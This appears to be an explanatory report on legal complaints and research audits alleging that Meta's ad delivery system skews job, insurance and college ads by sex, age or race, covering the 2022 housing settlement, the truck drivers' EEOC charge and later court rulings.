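# Complaints about how Meta delivers job, credit and education ads since the 2022 housing settlement

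## How Meta chooses who sees an ad, and what the 2022 settlement covered

Meta Platforms, formerly Facebook, Inc., owns Facebook, Instagram and Messenger and earns its money from advertising, about $114.9 billion in 2021 according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2022). Ads for homes, jobs and loans raise civil rights questions that most ads don't, because American anti-discrimination laws cover how these things are advertised as well as who gets them. In June 2022 Meta settled a federal lawsuit over how it delivered housing ads. Since then, truck drivers, civil rights groups, researchers and European equality bodies have argued that its software still steers other ads of this kind by sex, age or race, even when the advertiser asks to reach everyone.

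Advertisers and Meta each make some of the decisions about who sees an ad, and much of the dispute is about which of them made which decision. Advertisers can't see most of the decisions Meta makes.

### One job ad, two stages

An employer in the Raleigh and Durham area of North Carolina wanted truck drivers and bought an ad on Facebook. Romer-Friedman and Ebadolahi (2022), in *Real Women in Trucking v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, reproduce the ad together with Meta's own figures on who saw it. (They are lawyers for a drivers' association that has filed a discrimination charge against the company.)

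The first stage is audience selection. The advertiser uploads text and a picture, sets a budget, names a goal such as clicks on a link, and tells Meta which users may receive the ad. Meta puts housing, employment and credit ads in a special ad category, where advertisers cannot target by age, gender or ZIP code. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) says these advertisers also cannot target interests that appear to describe a protected group, and that any location they pick must have a radius of at least 15 miles. They can still target other interests, such as job hunting. The trucking employer chose adults of any gender, which was about as broad as the selection could be. Users who fit the advertiser's selection make up the eligible audience.

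An ordinary budget doesn't cover showing an ad to every eligible user, so in a second stage, called ad delivery, Meta's system decides which of them see it. In this case, 94% of the people who saw the ad were men and 5% were women. Only 11% were 55 or older, and the employer had not asked Meta to favor men or people under 55.

### How the auction works

Delivery runs through an auction that takes place each time a user is about to scroll past an advertising slot. Meta's system gathers the ads whose eligible audience includes that user, scores each of them, and shows the one with the highest score. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

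Total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for the action it wants. The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will take that action, such as clicking. The quality score reflects factors such as how often people hide the ad and whether its wording is sensational. Advertisers usually set only a budget and let Meta bid for them. As Imana and colleagues point out, this means that in practice Meta's machine learning controls all three values and the advertiser sees none of them.

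A small difference in the middle term can have a large effect. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and they use one average prediction for all men and another for all women, whereas the real system makes a separate prediction for each person.

| Invented example: a truck-driver ad | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Bid per click | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Estimated action rate | 2.2% | 1.8% |
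| Bid × estimated action rate | $0.22 | $0.18 |
| Ad quality score | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Total value | $0.27 | $0.23 |
| Slots available | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Slots won | 500 | 100 |

The predictions differ by four clicks per thousand impressions (the times an ad appears on a screen). If the strongest rival ad scores below $0.23 in 10% of slots, between $0.23 and $0.27 in 40%, and above $0.27 in the other 50%, the truck-driver ad wins 500 of the men's slots and 100 of the women's. Men then receive 83% of its impressions. A modest gap in scores can produce a wide gap in audience because only the winner of each auction is shown.

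The size of the gap between men and women depends on the competition. If rivals scored between the ad's two scores in only 5% of slots, and below both in 45%, the ad would win 500 men's slots and 450 women's, making the audience 53% male. The same prediction error, if it is one, can be almost harmless when few ads compete and severe when many do.

### Early results and later delivery

Meta bases the predictions on past behavior, including clicks, page visits and app installations. It has told advertisers that its system gets more efficient at delivering an ad the more it shows that ad, a statement the U.S. Department of Justice quoted against the company. An ad's early results therefore affect how the system delivers it later.

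If men and women in the invented example actually click on the ad at the same rate, 2%, the 500 showings to men bring about ten clicks and the 100 showings to women about two. One extra click raises the women's measured rate by a percentage point, but the men's by only a fifth of a point. The estimate for women therefore takes longer to become reliable, and each further slot that the ad loses among women delays its correction. A system that compared raw click counts instead of rates would do worse, because it would treat ten clicks against two as proof that men were the right audience.

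The Justice Department alleged a similar feedback loop over a longer period. Until 2019, Facebook let housing advertisers exclude whole groups of users. The department argued that because those users could not click on ads they never received, the stored data understated their interest, and the delivery system kept treating them as uninterested after the exclusions ended. No court ruled on that allegation. The mechanism is plausible, but the complaint does not include a measurement of how large the effect was.

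### The paired-ad test

The trucking ad alone cannot show that Meta's predictions were to blame for its audience. More men may have been online that week, or women may have cost more to reach because other advertisers compete harder for them, so a small budget reached mostly men. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this price effect in *Discrimination through optimization* by running the same ad on daily budgets from $1 to $50. Its audience went from over 55% men at the lowest budgets to under 45% at the highest.

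Researchers used pairs and larger sets of ads to separate the effect of Meta's predictions from the effect of ad prices. In a paired-ad test, the researcher runs two ads at the same time, with the same budget and eligible audience, and changes only the content. Prices, time of day and the mix of people online then affect both ads equally. If the audiences still differ, the cause is how the delivery system handles the content.

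Ali and colleagues advertised eleven kinds of job this way. Each job had five versions of the ad with different stock photographs (a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman, or no person), and every ad linked to real job listings. Facebook reports the gender of the people an ad reaches but not their race, so the team built its audience from North Carolina voter records, taking white voters from some media markets and Black voters from others. They could then use the locations Facebook reported as a proxy for race.

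The advertiser gave Facebook identical instructions for every ad, but the audiences differed by job. Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85% female, and the audience for taxi job ads was 75% Black.

They also tested when the skew begins. An ad for bodybuilding and another for cosmetics were skewed from the start of the run, before users had had much chance to react. When the team swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, the gender balance reversed within an hour, although men and women had not changed how often they clicked. In another experiment they made pictures 98% transparent, so users saw a white square but the image data remained in the file. Across all US users, the stereotypically masculine pictures reached an audience that was about 58% male and the feminine ones an audience that was about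 44% male, with no detectable difference between the visible and transparent versions. The most likely explanation is that Facebook's software classified each picture automatically and used that to predict who would respond. An ad can therefore be skewed from the start, though feedback during the run can add to the skew.

The researchers ran these ads themselves on the 2019 system, and the figures for lumber and cashier jobs are among their most extreme results. They did not claim that every lumber ad reaches the same sort of audience. The test also cannot show whether the system's predictions were accurate, since men may in fact click on lumber ads more often than women do. Meta has made a similar point, saying that younger people, for example, might be more interested in certain jobs, but it has conceded that such differences can reflect older inequalities. Its critics would answer that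 even an accurate prediction of who will click does not justify keeping a job ad from a woman who wants the job. The experiment does not settle that disagreement, but it did establish that broad targeting by an employer does not guarantee a broad audience. Other researchers have since applied the method to job and education ads.

### What the 2019 settlement changed

Facebook settled with its first group of critics shortly before Ali and colleagues published in April 2019. The ACLU's *Facebook Agrees to Sweeping Reforms to Curb Discriminatory Ad Targeting Practices* (2019) lists the American Civil Liberties Union, the Communications Workers of America, fair housing groups and individual job seekers among those who had brought cases since late 2016. The cases challenged how advertisers could select their audiences. Journalists had shown that a landlord could exclude users by "ethnic affinity",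 and employers had been hiding job ads from women and older people.

The settlement produced the limits that now define the special ad category. Facebook agreed to build a separate portal for housing, job and credit ads and, as ProPublica reported, to stop those advertisers from targeting any area smaller than a 15-mile radius. It also rebuilt its Lookalike Audience tool, which finds users who resemble an advertiser's existing customers, to ignore age, gender and ZIP code for these ads. The rebuilt version, Special Ad Audience, made audiences only slightly more balanced. The Justice Department later cited a test in which an all-male customer list produced an audience over 95% male, compared with 99% with the old tool, which suggests that a person's sex can be inferred quite well from other data.

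Facebook did not change how it delivered ads, since the 2019 settlement did not require it to. Ali and colleagues warned that the new limits on targeting could increase the delivery system's influence over who sees an ad. When advertisers cannot narrow their audience, Meta's system has a larger group to choose from and makes more of the selection.

### What the 2022 settlement covered

The government brought a case over ad delivery. The Department of Housing and Urban Development opened a complaint in August 2018 and formally charged Facebook on March 28, 2019, nine days after the civil rights groups announced their deal. Facebook chose to have the charge heard in federal court, so the case went to the Justice Department. After three years of negotiation, the Justice Department filed its lawsuit, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, and the settlement together on June 21, 2022.

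The suit rested on the Fair Housing Act, which bars housing discrimination by race, color, religion, sex, disability, familial status and national origin. It challenged the old targeting options, the lookalike tool and the delivery system. The U.S. Department of Justice called it the department's first case against algorithmic bias under the Act in *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*. The department alleged both disparate treatment, meaning that Meta treated people differently because of a protected trait, and disparate impact, meaning that a practice harmed a protected group without sufficient justification, whatever its purpose.

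The department had run its own tests of ad delivery. It placed more than 150 ads for houses in two neighboring New York towns, one over 60% African-American and the other over 90% white, and aimed them at equal numbers of Black and white users matched on income, sex and age. Over more than 80,000 deliveries, ads for the mostly white town went disproportionately to white users, and ads for the majority-Black town went disproportionately to Black users. The department called the steering substantial and highly significant but published no percentages. Because the parties settled, Meta never had to answer the results in court.

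Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act allowed. It gave up Special Ad Audience for housing ads, kept the 2019 targeting limits, and promised to build a Variance Reduction System, which brings the audience that sees a housing ad closer to the eligible audience by sex and estimated race. If the parties had not agreed on targets for that system, the settlement would have lapsed at the end of 2022 and the department could have gone back to court. They reached an agreement, and the department's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* (January 2023) gave the end of court oversight as June 27, 2026, four years after the judge approved the deal.

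The settlement's obligations apply only to housing ads. The agreement defines these fairly broadly, as ads for a specific home to rent or buy or for a specific real-estate transaction, including mortgages, homeowner's insurance and appraisals. It doesn't cover ads for car loans, credit cards, jobs or college courses. The government likewise released only its Fair Housing Act claims, not other claims by federal agencies.

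### Why other ads need other laws

The Justice Department could hardly have obtained more under the Fair Housing Act, which covers dwellings and related transactions. The Act also does not prohibit age discrimination, which matters a great deal to older job seekers.

Job ads come under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin, and under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967. Complaints go first to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission rather than the housing department. The housing law applies to anyone who makes, prints or publishes a discriminatory housing ad, which can include a platform, but Title VII's rule on job ads applies to employers, employment agencies and unions. A complainant therefore has to explain which of these Meta is when it delivers someone else's ad.

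The Equal Credit Opportunity Act is the main statute for loans, and Ali and colleagues cite a federal rule that forbids lenders from discouraging would-be applicants on a prohibited ground. Education has no close counterpart to the housing law's advertising clause. The best-known federal statutes, Title VI on race and Title IX on sex, bind schools that take federal money, so a case against an advertising platform may have to rest on state or local law.

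According to Imana and colleagues, Meta extended the Variance Reduction System to job and credit ads, though the settlement did not require it to. Education ads are in neither that system nor the special ad category.

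## The 2022 charge by Real Women in Trucking over job ads

The housing settlement did not cover job ads. Less than six months later, on December 1, 2022, Real Women in Trucking filed a charge against Meta over job ads with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the laws against job discrimination. The association, a nonprofit founded by experienced women truck drivers, filed on behalf of its members and all other Facebook users who had missed job ads because of their sex or age since January 1, 2020. Its president, Desiree Wood, said truckers commonly use Facebook to find work, according to Gupta Wessler's *Women truck drivers file complaint against Meta for algorithmic discrimination* (2022), a release from one of the two organizations representing the drivers.

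A charge asks the EEOC to investigate, and workers must file one before they can sue under Title VII or the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. National Law Review's *Final Impact?* (2025) describes the possible outcomes. The EEOC dismisses the charge if it finds no reasonable cause to believe it. If it finds cause, it must try to negotiate an end to the practice, and it can sue if that fails. It can also issue a right-to-sue letter, which leaves the worker to sue without the agency. The EEOC has not publicly ruled on any of the drivers' allegations.

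### The ads

Meta doesn't usually publish figures on who saw a job ad. Its public archive, the Ad Library, gives viewers' age and gender only for ads Meta has classed as being about social issues, elections or politics. Some job ads had been classed that way, intentionally or by accident. The drivers' lawyers, Romer-Friedman and Ebadolahi, collected more than 75 of them from 2020 to 2022, including the North Carolina truck-driver ad. All were open to adults of any gender.

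| Job advertised | Sex that saw the ad less | Viewers aged 55 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver, North Carolina | 5% women (94% men) | 11% |
| Fleet mechanic, Chicago | under 1% women | 9% |
| Heating and cooling technician | 3% women | 2% |
| Entry-level firefighter | 14% women | 10% |
| Administrative assistant at a school | 2% men | 6% |
| Homecare aide | 6% men | 1% |
| Nurse in correctional institutions | 22% men | 18% |

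The lawyers compared the ads' audiences with the 41 million American users whom Meta's ad-buying tool listed in October 2022 as interested in job hunting. About 54% of these users were women. The lawyers put the share aged 55 or over at 28%, although their own breakdown adds up to 29%. Comparing with all adult American users instead would make little difference for sex, since 52% of them were women. It would matter somewhat more for age, since only 23% were 55 or over, but nearly all the ads in the collection had audiences with a share well below that too.

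Men see more of the ads for manual and technical work, and women see more of the ads for care and office work. Older people see fewer of both. The lawyers say men still get a modest share of the ads for "women's" jobs, while women get almost none of the ads for "men's" jobs. That is true of many of their examples, but the school's ad had an audience that was only 2% men, which is as lopsided as most of the trucking and repair ads.

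Some of these employers presumably wanted a wider audience. The fire department that placed the entry-level ad wrote that it had received very few applications so far.

### Ads closed to older people

The drivers separately claimed that Meta still let employers select the audience for job ads by age. Facebook had promised in the 2019 settlement to detect job ads automatically and stop employers from doing this. The lawyers found three ads from September 2022 that employers had limited by age. Portland's transportation bureau advertised for engineers only to people aged 25 to 54, and Meta showed the ad at least 30,000 times. Poder Latinx excluded everyone over 54 from its job ad, and a Sacramento youth arts program excluded everyone over 64 from its ad for teaching artists.

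Meta eventually took the Portland ad down for breaking its advertising policies, which suggests that it recognized the ad as a job ad too late. It had not labeled the other two as employment ads, though both contained the word "hiring". Three ads show that the detection system had gaps, but not how large they were. The employers share the blame for the age limits, which they chose themselves, but not for how Meta delivers ads.

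### How far the ads support the claim

The 75 ads prove that extreme skews happened, but they don't show how common the skews were, because they aren't a random sample. Most job ads are never classified as political, and the lawyers picked their examples from those that were. They report that most of the ads they found had significant disparities, but they don't say how many they looked at. On one day in November 2022, Facebook was running over 34,000 job ads that contained the word "hiring".

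The lawyers also didn't know which interests each employer had selected. A trucking company might have targeted people interested in trucks, most of whom are men. The lawyers answered this objection with Meta's figures, which showed that women made up 51% of users interested in construction, 49% of those interested in landscaping, and 41% of those interested in "Trucks". If the North Carolina employer had selected "Trucks" and the local mix matched the national one, men would have been 58% of the eligible audience and 94% of the viewers, and women 41% of the eligible audience and 5% of the viewers. An eligible man would still have been about 13 times as likely as an eligible woman to see the ad.

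Besides choosing interests, employers could use Special Ad Audience for at least part of this period. In the Justice Department's test, the audiences this tool produced largely matched the sex balance of the customer list used to create them. A trucking company that uploaded a list of its drivers could therefore have had very few women in its eligible audience. Meta's software would still have chosen those people, but the skew would have come from audience selection rather than delivery. Employers who did this could be identified from Meta's records.

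Another weakness of the age figures is that the baseline counts all users equally, however often they log on. If older users scroll less, they would see fewer ads of every kind. This could explain some of the shortfall, but it probably doesn't explain an ad with 1% of its viewers over 54.

Truck drivers generally need a commercial driver's license, and if many more men than women around Raleigh hold one, even an ad shown only to license holders would have a mostly male audience. Romer-Friedman and Ebadolahi reply that Meta's predictions about groups far outweigh what it knows about individuals, so a female mechanic looking for work is far less likely to see an ad for a mechanic's job than a similar man. Audience totals can't confirm this, because they don't separate qualified viewers from unqualified ones.

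### A test that controlled for qualifications

Researchers had already tackled the qualifications problem with a paired-ad test. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, advertised pairs of real jobs that required similar skills but whose existing workforces differed by sex:

- Delivery drivers at Domino's, where 98% of drivers were men, and at Instacart, where more than half were women.
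- Software engineers at Nvidia and at Netflix, which had a higher share of women in technical jobs.
- Sales staff at a car dealership and at a jeweler. Nationally, women held about 18% of such jobs at car dealers and 62% at jewelers.

Both ads in a pair had neutral pictures and text and were aimed at the same audience. Even if more men than women in that audience were qualified to deliver food, they were qualified to deliver it for either company. Qualifications therefore can't explain a difference between the people who saw one ad and the people who saw the other.

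To check that a difference wasn't chance, the team calculated a Z-score:

Z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the women's shares of the two ads' audiences, s is their share of both audiences combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the audience sizes, which the team measured in impressions. The team counted a score above 1.96 as significant. For example, two hypothetical ads with 1,000 impressions each and audiences 55% and 45% female would score about 4.5. The formula assumes that impressions are independent, which only the platform can check.

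The team ran each pair three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn in February 2021. On Facebook, all nine runs showed a significant skew that matched the existing workforce, with relatively more women seeing the ads for Instacart, Netflix and the jeweler. The scores for the sales jobs were 11 or higher. On LinkedIn, only one run showed a significant skew, and only barely. The LinkedIn result is less certain because the researchers had to infer sex from users' counties, and LinkedIn withheld the county for 31% to 43% of impressions. Still, it suggests that a large platform can deliver job ads with less skew than Facebook.

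Imana and colleagues also tested whether the advertiser's choice of goal caused the skew. They first asked for conversions, meaning people likely to act on the ad, and then repeated the Facebook runs asking only for reach, meaning as many people as possible. The gaps shrank, but at least two of the three runs for each type of job still showed a significant skew. Asking for conversions may therefore make the skew worse, but Facebook also skewed delivery when the advertiser asked only for reach.

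This is better evidence about cause than the drivers' collection, though it is narrower. It rules out differences in qualifications as an explanation, but not differences in interest, since women may click more on an Instacart ad than on a Domino's ad. The researchers think such differences don't justify showing women fewer ads for a job they are equally able to do. They tested three kinds of job, none of them trucking, and did not test age. Their ads ran before Meta built the Variance Reduction System, so the results describe an older version of Meta's ad delivery.

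### Is Meta an employment agency?

Even a proven skew would break federal employment law only if that law applies to Meta. Title VII and the age discrimination law both define an employment agency as anyone who regularly undertakes to procure employees for an employer, with or without pay. Romer-Friedman and Ebadolahi argue that Meta fits this definition because it identifies people who are looking for work, predicts which of them will respond to a particular employer, shows them the ad, sends them to the employer's website and sometimes hosts the application form.

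Facebook had rejected this description in an earlier job-ad lawsuit. It compared itself to a newspaper that prints classified ads and argued that a newspaper is not an employment agency.

The drivers' lawyers reply that a 1960s newspaper sold every reader the same page, whereas Meta picks the readers for each ad. Newspapers then sorted job ads into "Male" and "Female" columns, but a woman could still read both, while a woman on Facebook may never learn that a job exists. The lawyers also argue that some newspapers did count as employment agencies. In *Morrow v. Mississippi Publishers* (1972), a federal court held that a newspaper could be liable as one if it took an active part in classifying job ads by sex. EEOC guidance also distinguishes papers that merely print ads from papers that control discriminatory listings.

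The comparison is good but has limits. *Morrow* is a single trial-court decision about columns that openly told readers which sex an employer wanted, and Meta publishes no such label. A court would have to decide whether choosing an ad's viewers by predicted response classifies jobs or workers, or is just a more efficient way to distribute ads. Imana and colleagues, who are critical of Facebook's ad delivery, thought it unclear whether Title VII applies to ad platforms. Meta may also invoke Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for other people's content.

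The drivers have other legal arguments if the agency argument fails. Meta advertises its own jobs on Facebook, and for those ads it is an ordinary employer. Some state and local laws forbid anyone to aid and abet discrimination by an employer, and others define "employer" to include those who act on an employer's behalf.

### The claims against Meta

The drivers' first claim is that Meta published ads indicating a preference for one sex or age group. Such a preference is normally in an ad's wording, as in an ad for a "recent college graduate". The drivers' lawyers argue that choosing who receives an ad can also indicate a preference. The EEOC partly supported this view in 2019, when it found that several employers had broken the law by limiting their Facebook job ads to men or younger people. But those employers had excluded people outright, while Meta's delivery system lowers a person's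 chance of seeing an ad without necessarily reducing it to zero. The drivers want the EEOC to treat both practices the same way.

The charge's disparate treatment claim is that Meta used sex and age themselves to decide who saw job ads. This claim can succeed even if no one at Meta wanted to keep women out of trucking. The main evidence is a Facebook help page that listed age and gender among the information Facebook could use to choose a user's ads. The page was about ads in general, so the claim may depend on what data the system used for job ads. An EEOC investigation could establish that, but the audience figures can't.

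The drivers' fallback argument is disparate impact. If the system did not use sex or age directly, it may have used correlated data, such as a user's interests or the Facebook groups they had joined. The drivers would then have to show that this harmed women or older people, and Meta could defend the practice as a business necessity. The lawyers respond that Meta could predict relevance from less discriminatory data.

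In a brief public reply, Meta said it was reviewing the complaint and testing a new system, according to FX Empire's *Facebook's skewed audience for job ads draws new complaint*. Meta called fairness in ads an industry-wide challenge and said it was working on the problem with civil rights groups, academics and regulators. The new system was the one Meta had promised for housing ads. It adjusts for sex and estimated race but not age, so it could address only part of the charge.

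### What has happened since

Lawyers from AARP Foundation, the charitable affiliate of AARP, an association for older Americans, joined the case in December 2023. AARP said at the time that the EEOC was investigating the charge. The drivers were seeking compensation and changes to how Meta delivers job ads.

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and on September 15 the EEOC told its offices to close all charges "premised solely" on disparate impact by the end of the month. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025) reported that workers would receive right-to-sue letters and have 90 days to go to court.

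The drivers' charge should have stayed open after that order because it alleges disparate treatment as well as disparate impact, and the law firm Benesch noted that charges alleging both could continue. But the EEOC said it would not bring or continue lawsuits over disparate impact, so the drivers can expect its help only if they can show that Meta used sex or age itself, or otherwise discriminated on purpose. The advertising claim is also safest if it rests on that proof.

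Those claims still match the EEOC's stated priorities. Its enforcement plan for 2024 to 2028 includes targeted job ads and the steering of workers by sex or age, according to *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), an annual review by the employment law firm Seyfarth Shaw. But the agency has cut many of its statisticians and labor economists, the firm reports, and it would be hard to investigate Meta's delivery system without them.

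The change in policy doesn't stop the drivers from taking a disparate impact claim to court themselves. Leah Cross, an Amazon delivery driver, sued the EEOC after it closed her charge, and a federal judge dismissed her case on November 25, 2025. The judge found that she had no standing to sue the agency but could still sue Amazon, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Cross v. U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission*.

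Disparate impact claims may soon be harder to win. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's Title VII guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reported that the office would limit liability to practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. That opinion doesn't bind the courts, but according to Law360's *Employment Authority*, a disparate impact case is headed to the Supreme Court and may have wider effects in employment law.

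No outcome of the drivers' charge is public. In May 2026, AARP's *Litigation Cases* still listed it as before the EEOC, with no decision. Title VII bars the agency from making charges public, so it could have closed this one or issued a right-to-sue letter without announcing it.

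## Rulings on insurance and education ads in the United States and job ads in Europe

While the truck drivers waited for the EEOC, courts and equality bodies elsewhere ruled on similar complaints about Meta. Courts in California and Washington, D.C. allowed lawsuits over insurance ads and college ads to continue, without deciding whether the allegations were true. Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France concluded, in non-binding decisions, that Meta delivered job ads in a way that discriminated by sex.

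### Insurance ads in California

In 2020 Samantha Liapes brought a class action against Facebook on behalf of women and older people who had not been shown insurance ads. She was 48, had no life insurance and was interested in buying some. The California Court of Appeal recounted in *Liapes v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023) that one insurer's ad had gone only to people aged 25 to 45, another's only to men aged 30 to 64, and a third's only to men aged 30 to 49. She had also not been shown eight ads for car insurance or for services that compare car insurance prices.

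The age and gender limits came from audience selection, where insurers could still choose both. Liapes also alleged that Facebook's delivery system relied heavily on age and gender even when an insurer had asked to reach everyone. She cited earlier research, including an audit of over 100,000 Facebook ads in which credit ads were more likely to go to a larger share of men than of women.

Liapes sued under the Unruh Civil Rights Act, which entitles people in California to full and equal service from businesses. Outside some disability cases, the act covers only intentional discrimination, so a skewed audience isn't enough by itself to prove a violation. Facebook argued that its tools were neutral, that it had only followed the insurers' choices, and that Liapes might have received other ads that were worth more to her. A trial judge agreed that the tools were neutral and ruled for Facebook.

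The appeal judges reversed that decision on September 21, 2023. They reasoned that a system is not neutral if it expressly uses age and gender to decide who gets an ad, and that a business can't excuse discrimination by pointing to its profits. They noted that Facebook had advised advertisers with mostly female customers to consider excluding men. They also said that a skewed audience could help to prove intent but was not enough alone. But at this stage they had to assume that Liapes had described the delivery system correctly. She still had to prove that it used age and gender, and the truck drivers must prove the same for their disparate treatment claim.

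### Why Section 230 did not protect Facebook

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability for what other people post by barring courts from treating a service as the publisher or speaker of that content. The standard example is a message board whose users write all the messages. A service loses this protection for content that it helps to create or develop.

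The California judges compared Facebook with Roommates.com, a website that matched people renting out rooms with people looking for one. Its users had to state the gender, sexual orientation and family status they wanted in a tenant, and the site used the answers to decide which listings people saw. A federal appeals court ruled in 2008 that Section 230 did not protect the site, because it had helped develop the discriminatory content. The California judges said Facebook likewise made users disclose their age and gender and then gave insurers menus for excluding people on those grounds. They applied the same reasoning to ad delivery, and considered Facebook "more akin to a content developer" because its algorithm used age and gender to choose who saw an ad.

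The argument about the menus is easier to accept than the argument about delivery. An insurer that excludes women has expressed a discriminatory preference, and Facebook's menu helped it do so. When an insurer targets everyone and the algorithm shows the ad mostly to men, the insurer still wrote the whole ad, and it is less obvious what content Facebook developed. The difference matters for job ads because Facebook removed their age and gender menus after the 2019 settlement, and most of the dispute is about delivery.

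Goldman (2023), in *Does California's Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting?*, objected more broadly that the court had treated targeting an ad as equivalent to selling a product, and had ignored that insurers routinely set life insurance prices by age and gender. The California Supreme Court declined to review the decision in January 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Facebook Denied Review for Alleged Discriminatory Ad Algorithms* (2024). The ruling therefore remains precedent in California, though it left Facebook free to contest the facts.

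### An experiment with college ads

In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) tested whether Meta delivers college ads differently by race. They adapted their paired-ad test for job ads, pairing ads from for-profit colleges with ads from public universities. Black students make up 25% of students at American for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. Critics have accused for-profit colleges of aiming their marketing at racial minorities, and earlier studies found that students at these colleges default on loans more often and earn less than comparable students elsewhere. The researchers suspected that Meta's system had learned from this history and would repeat it.

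The researchers looked for colleges that were easy to get into, offered online part-time degrees, had at least 5,000 students and already advertised on Meta. Three for-profit colleges and nine public universities met these conditions. The researchers then matched each for-profit college with a public university that had a much larger share of white students.

| For-profit college | Students | Public university | Students |
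|---|---|---|---|
| Strayer University | 79% Black, 13% white | Colorado State University | 7% Black, 64% white |
| American InterContinental University | 29% Black, 26% white | Fort Hays State University | 2% Black, 50% white |
| Monroe College | 42% Black, 3% white | Arizona State University | 7% Black, 58% white |

The researchers used North Carolina voter records to infer viewers' race from their location, as Ali and colleagues had. Each audience combined 15,000 Black voters from one group of media markets, including Raleigh, with 15,000 white voters from another, including Charlotte. They repeated each test with the markets swapped so that they would not mistake a difference between cities for one between races.

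The two ads in each pair ran at the same time for 24 hours, each with a $50 budget and the goal of bringing people to the college's website. The team ran three sets of tests between April 2023 and April 2024. Each set had three pairs of colleges and two versions of the audience, so the main experiments had 18 paired runs and 36 ads in total.

The first set used neutral ads, with a campus picture or logo and headlines that differed only in the college's name. The second used the colleges' real ads, which showed students' faces. For the third, the researchers replaced the for-profit colleges with DeVry, Grand Canyon and Keiser, three large private universities whose marketing or recruitment had drawn legal scrutiny. Keiser was once for-profit but is now a nonprofit. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group that later sued Meta over these findings, gives exact percentages for one run in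 each set.

| Type of ad | Runs in which the private college's audience had the larger Black share | Statistically significant runs | Black share in one run: private college and public university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 6 of 6 | 5 | 54.0% and 46.6% |
| Real ads with faces | 6 of 6 | 6 | 54.6% and 42.4% |
| Colleges with past legal scrutiny | 6 of 6 | 4 | 52.6% and 44.3% |

The team used much the same significance test as in the job study, but looked only for a skew in the expected direction and set the threshold at 1.64. Every ad reached at least 1,500 people. With two audiences of that size, a gap of about three percentage points would be significant, so the 7.4-point gap in the neutral example is unlikely to be due to chance. Running several tests makes a chance result more likely, but the results held up after a correction for this.

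These gaps are much smaller than those in the truckers' collection of job ads. Half the selected audience was Black, and in the neutral example the public university's ad still reached an audience that was 46.6% Black. Black users still saw ads for public universities, but Meta was changing the mix of college ads they saw. A change of that size could still affect many people, since education is one of Meta's larger advertising categories.

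Faces in the ads increased the skew. For the Strayer and Colorado State pair, one measured gap was 7 points with neutral ads and 11 with real ones. The researchers had chosen real ads showing a Black student for each for-profit college and a white student for each public university, because those faces were more common in the colleges' own advertising. The colleges' choice of pictures therefore contributed to the larger gap. The neutral ads are better evidence of how Meta's system responds to the college alone.

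### How far the college results reach

The researchers chose colleges with very different student bodies to expose any bias, so their results do not estimate the average skew across college ads. The viewers in the main tests were all North Carolina voters. Extra tests used Florida and North Carolina as the two locations. In those tests, the audience for an ad for the same for-profit college was about 52% Black in one version and 70% Black when the researchers swapped the states. Location affected the percentages, so the researchers relied on the difference between two ads shown to the same audience.

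The experiment also can't rule out a real difference in interest. A Black user may be more likely to have heard of Strayer, or to know someone who went there, and so be more likely to click. The team tried to limit this effect by choosing non-elite colleges and advertising them far from their campuses, but could not eliminate it. The team also could not tell whether Meta's system used race, something correlated with race, or the college's past audience.

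Imana and colleagues argue that the reason for the skew matters less under disparate impact law, because evidence of a skewed outcome can shift the burden to Meta to justify it. This is reasonable where disparate impact law applies to the platform, but it doesn't show that Meta lacks a justification.

### The college ads lawsuit in Washington

The Equal Rights Center sued Meta in the Superior Court of the District of Columbia on February 11, 2025, on behalf of Black Facebook and Instagram users in the city. It alleged that Meta steers ads for for-profit colleges toward Black users and ads for public colleges toward white users. The complaint relied mainly on the 2024 experiment and did not describe any college-ad tests in Washington. The center also listed data from which Meta could infer race, such as the groups people join. In one example, Meta's tracking code on the website of the ACT,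 a college entrance exam, had recorded what students entered about their ethnicity.

The center sued under two local laws. The D.C. Human Rights Act forbids businesses that serve the public from denying anyone full and equal enjoyment of their services because of race, and it also covers practices that have this effect unintentionally. The Consumer Protection Procedures Act forbids unfair or deceptive trade practices and lets public interest groups sue on behalf of consumers. The center argued that Meta broke the consumer law by discriminating and by telling users that it chose ads for their relevance when it chose them partly by race. It asked for damages and a court order requiring Meta to stop.

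Under this approach, the center only has to show that Meta is a business that provides a service to its users, and the center treats personalized ads as part of that service. The center does not have to show that Meta is an employment agency, which was a problem for the truck drivers.

Meta asked the Superior Court of the District of Columbia to dismiss the case. Judge Yvonne Williams refused on July 24, 2025, and answered Meta's defenses in her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*.

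Meta first argued that the center had not identified specific consumers who could sue or said how many Black users in Washington had received these ads. Williams replied that Black users of the two platforms in the city were a clear enough group, and that the center's right to bring the case did not depend on its chances of winning.

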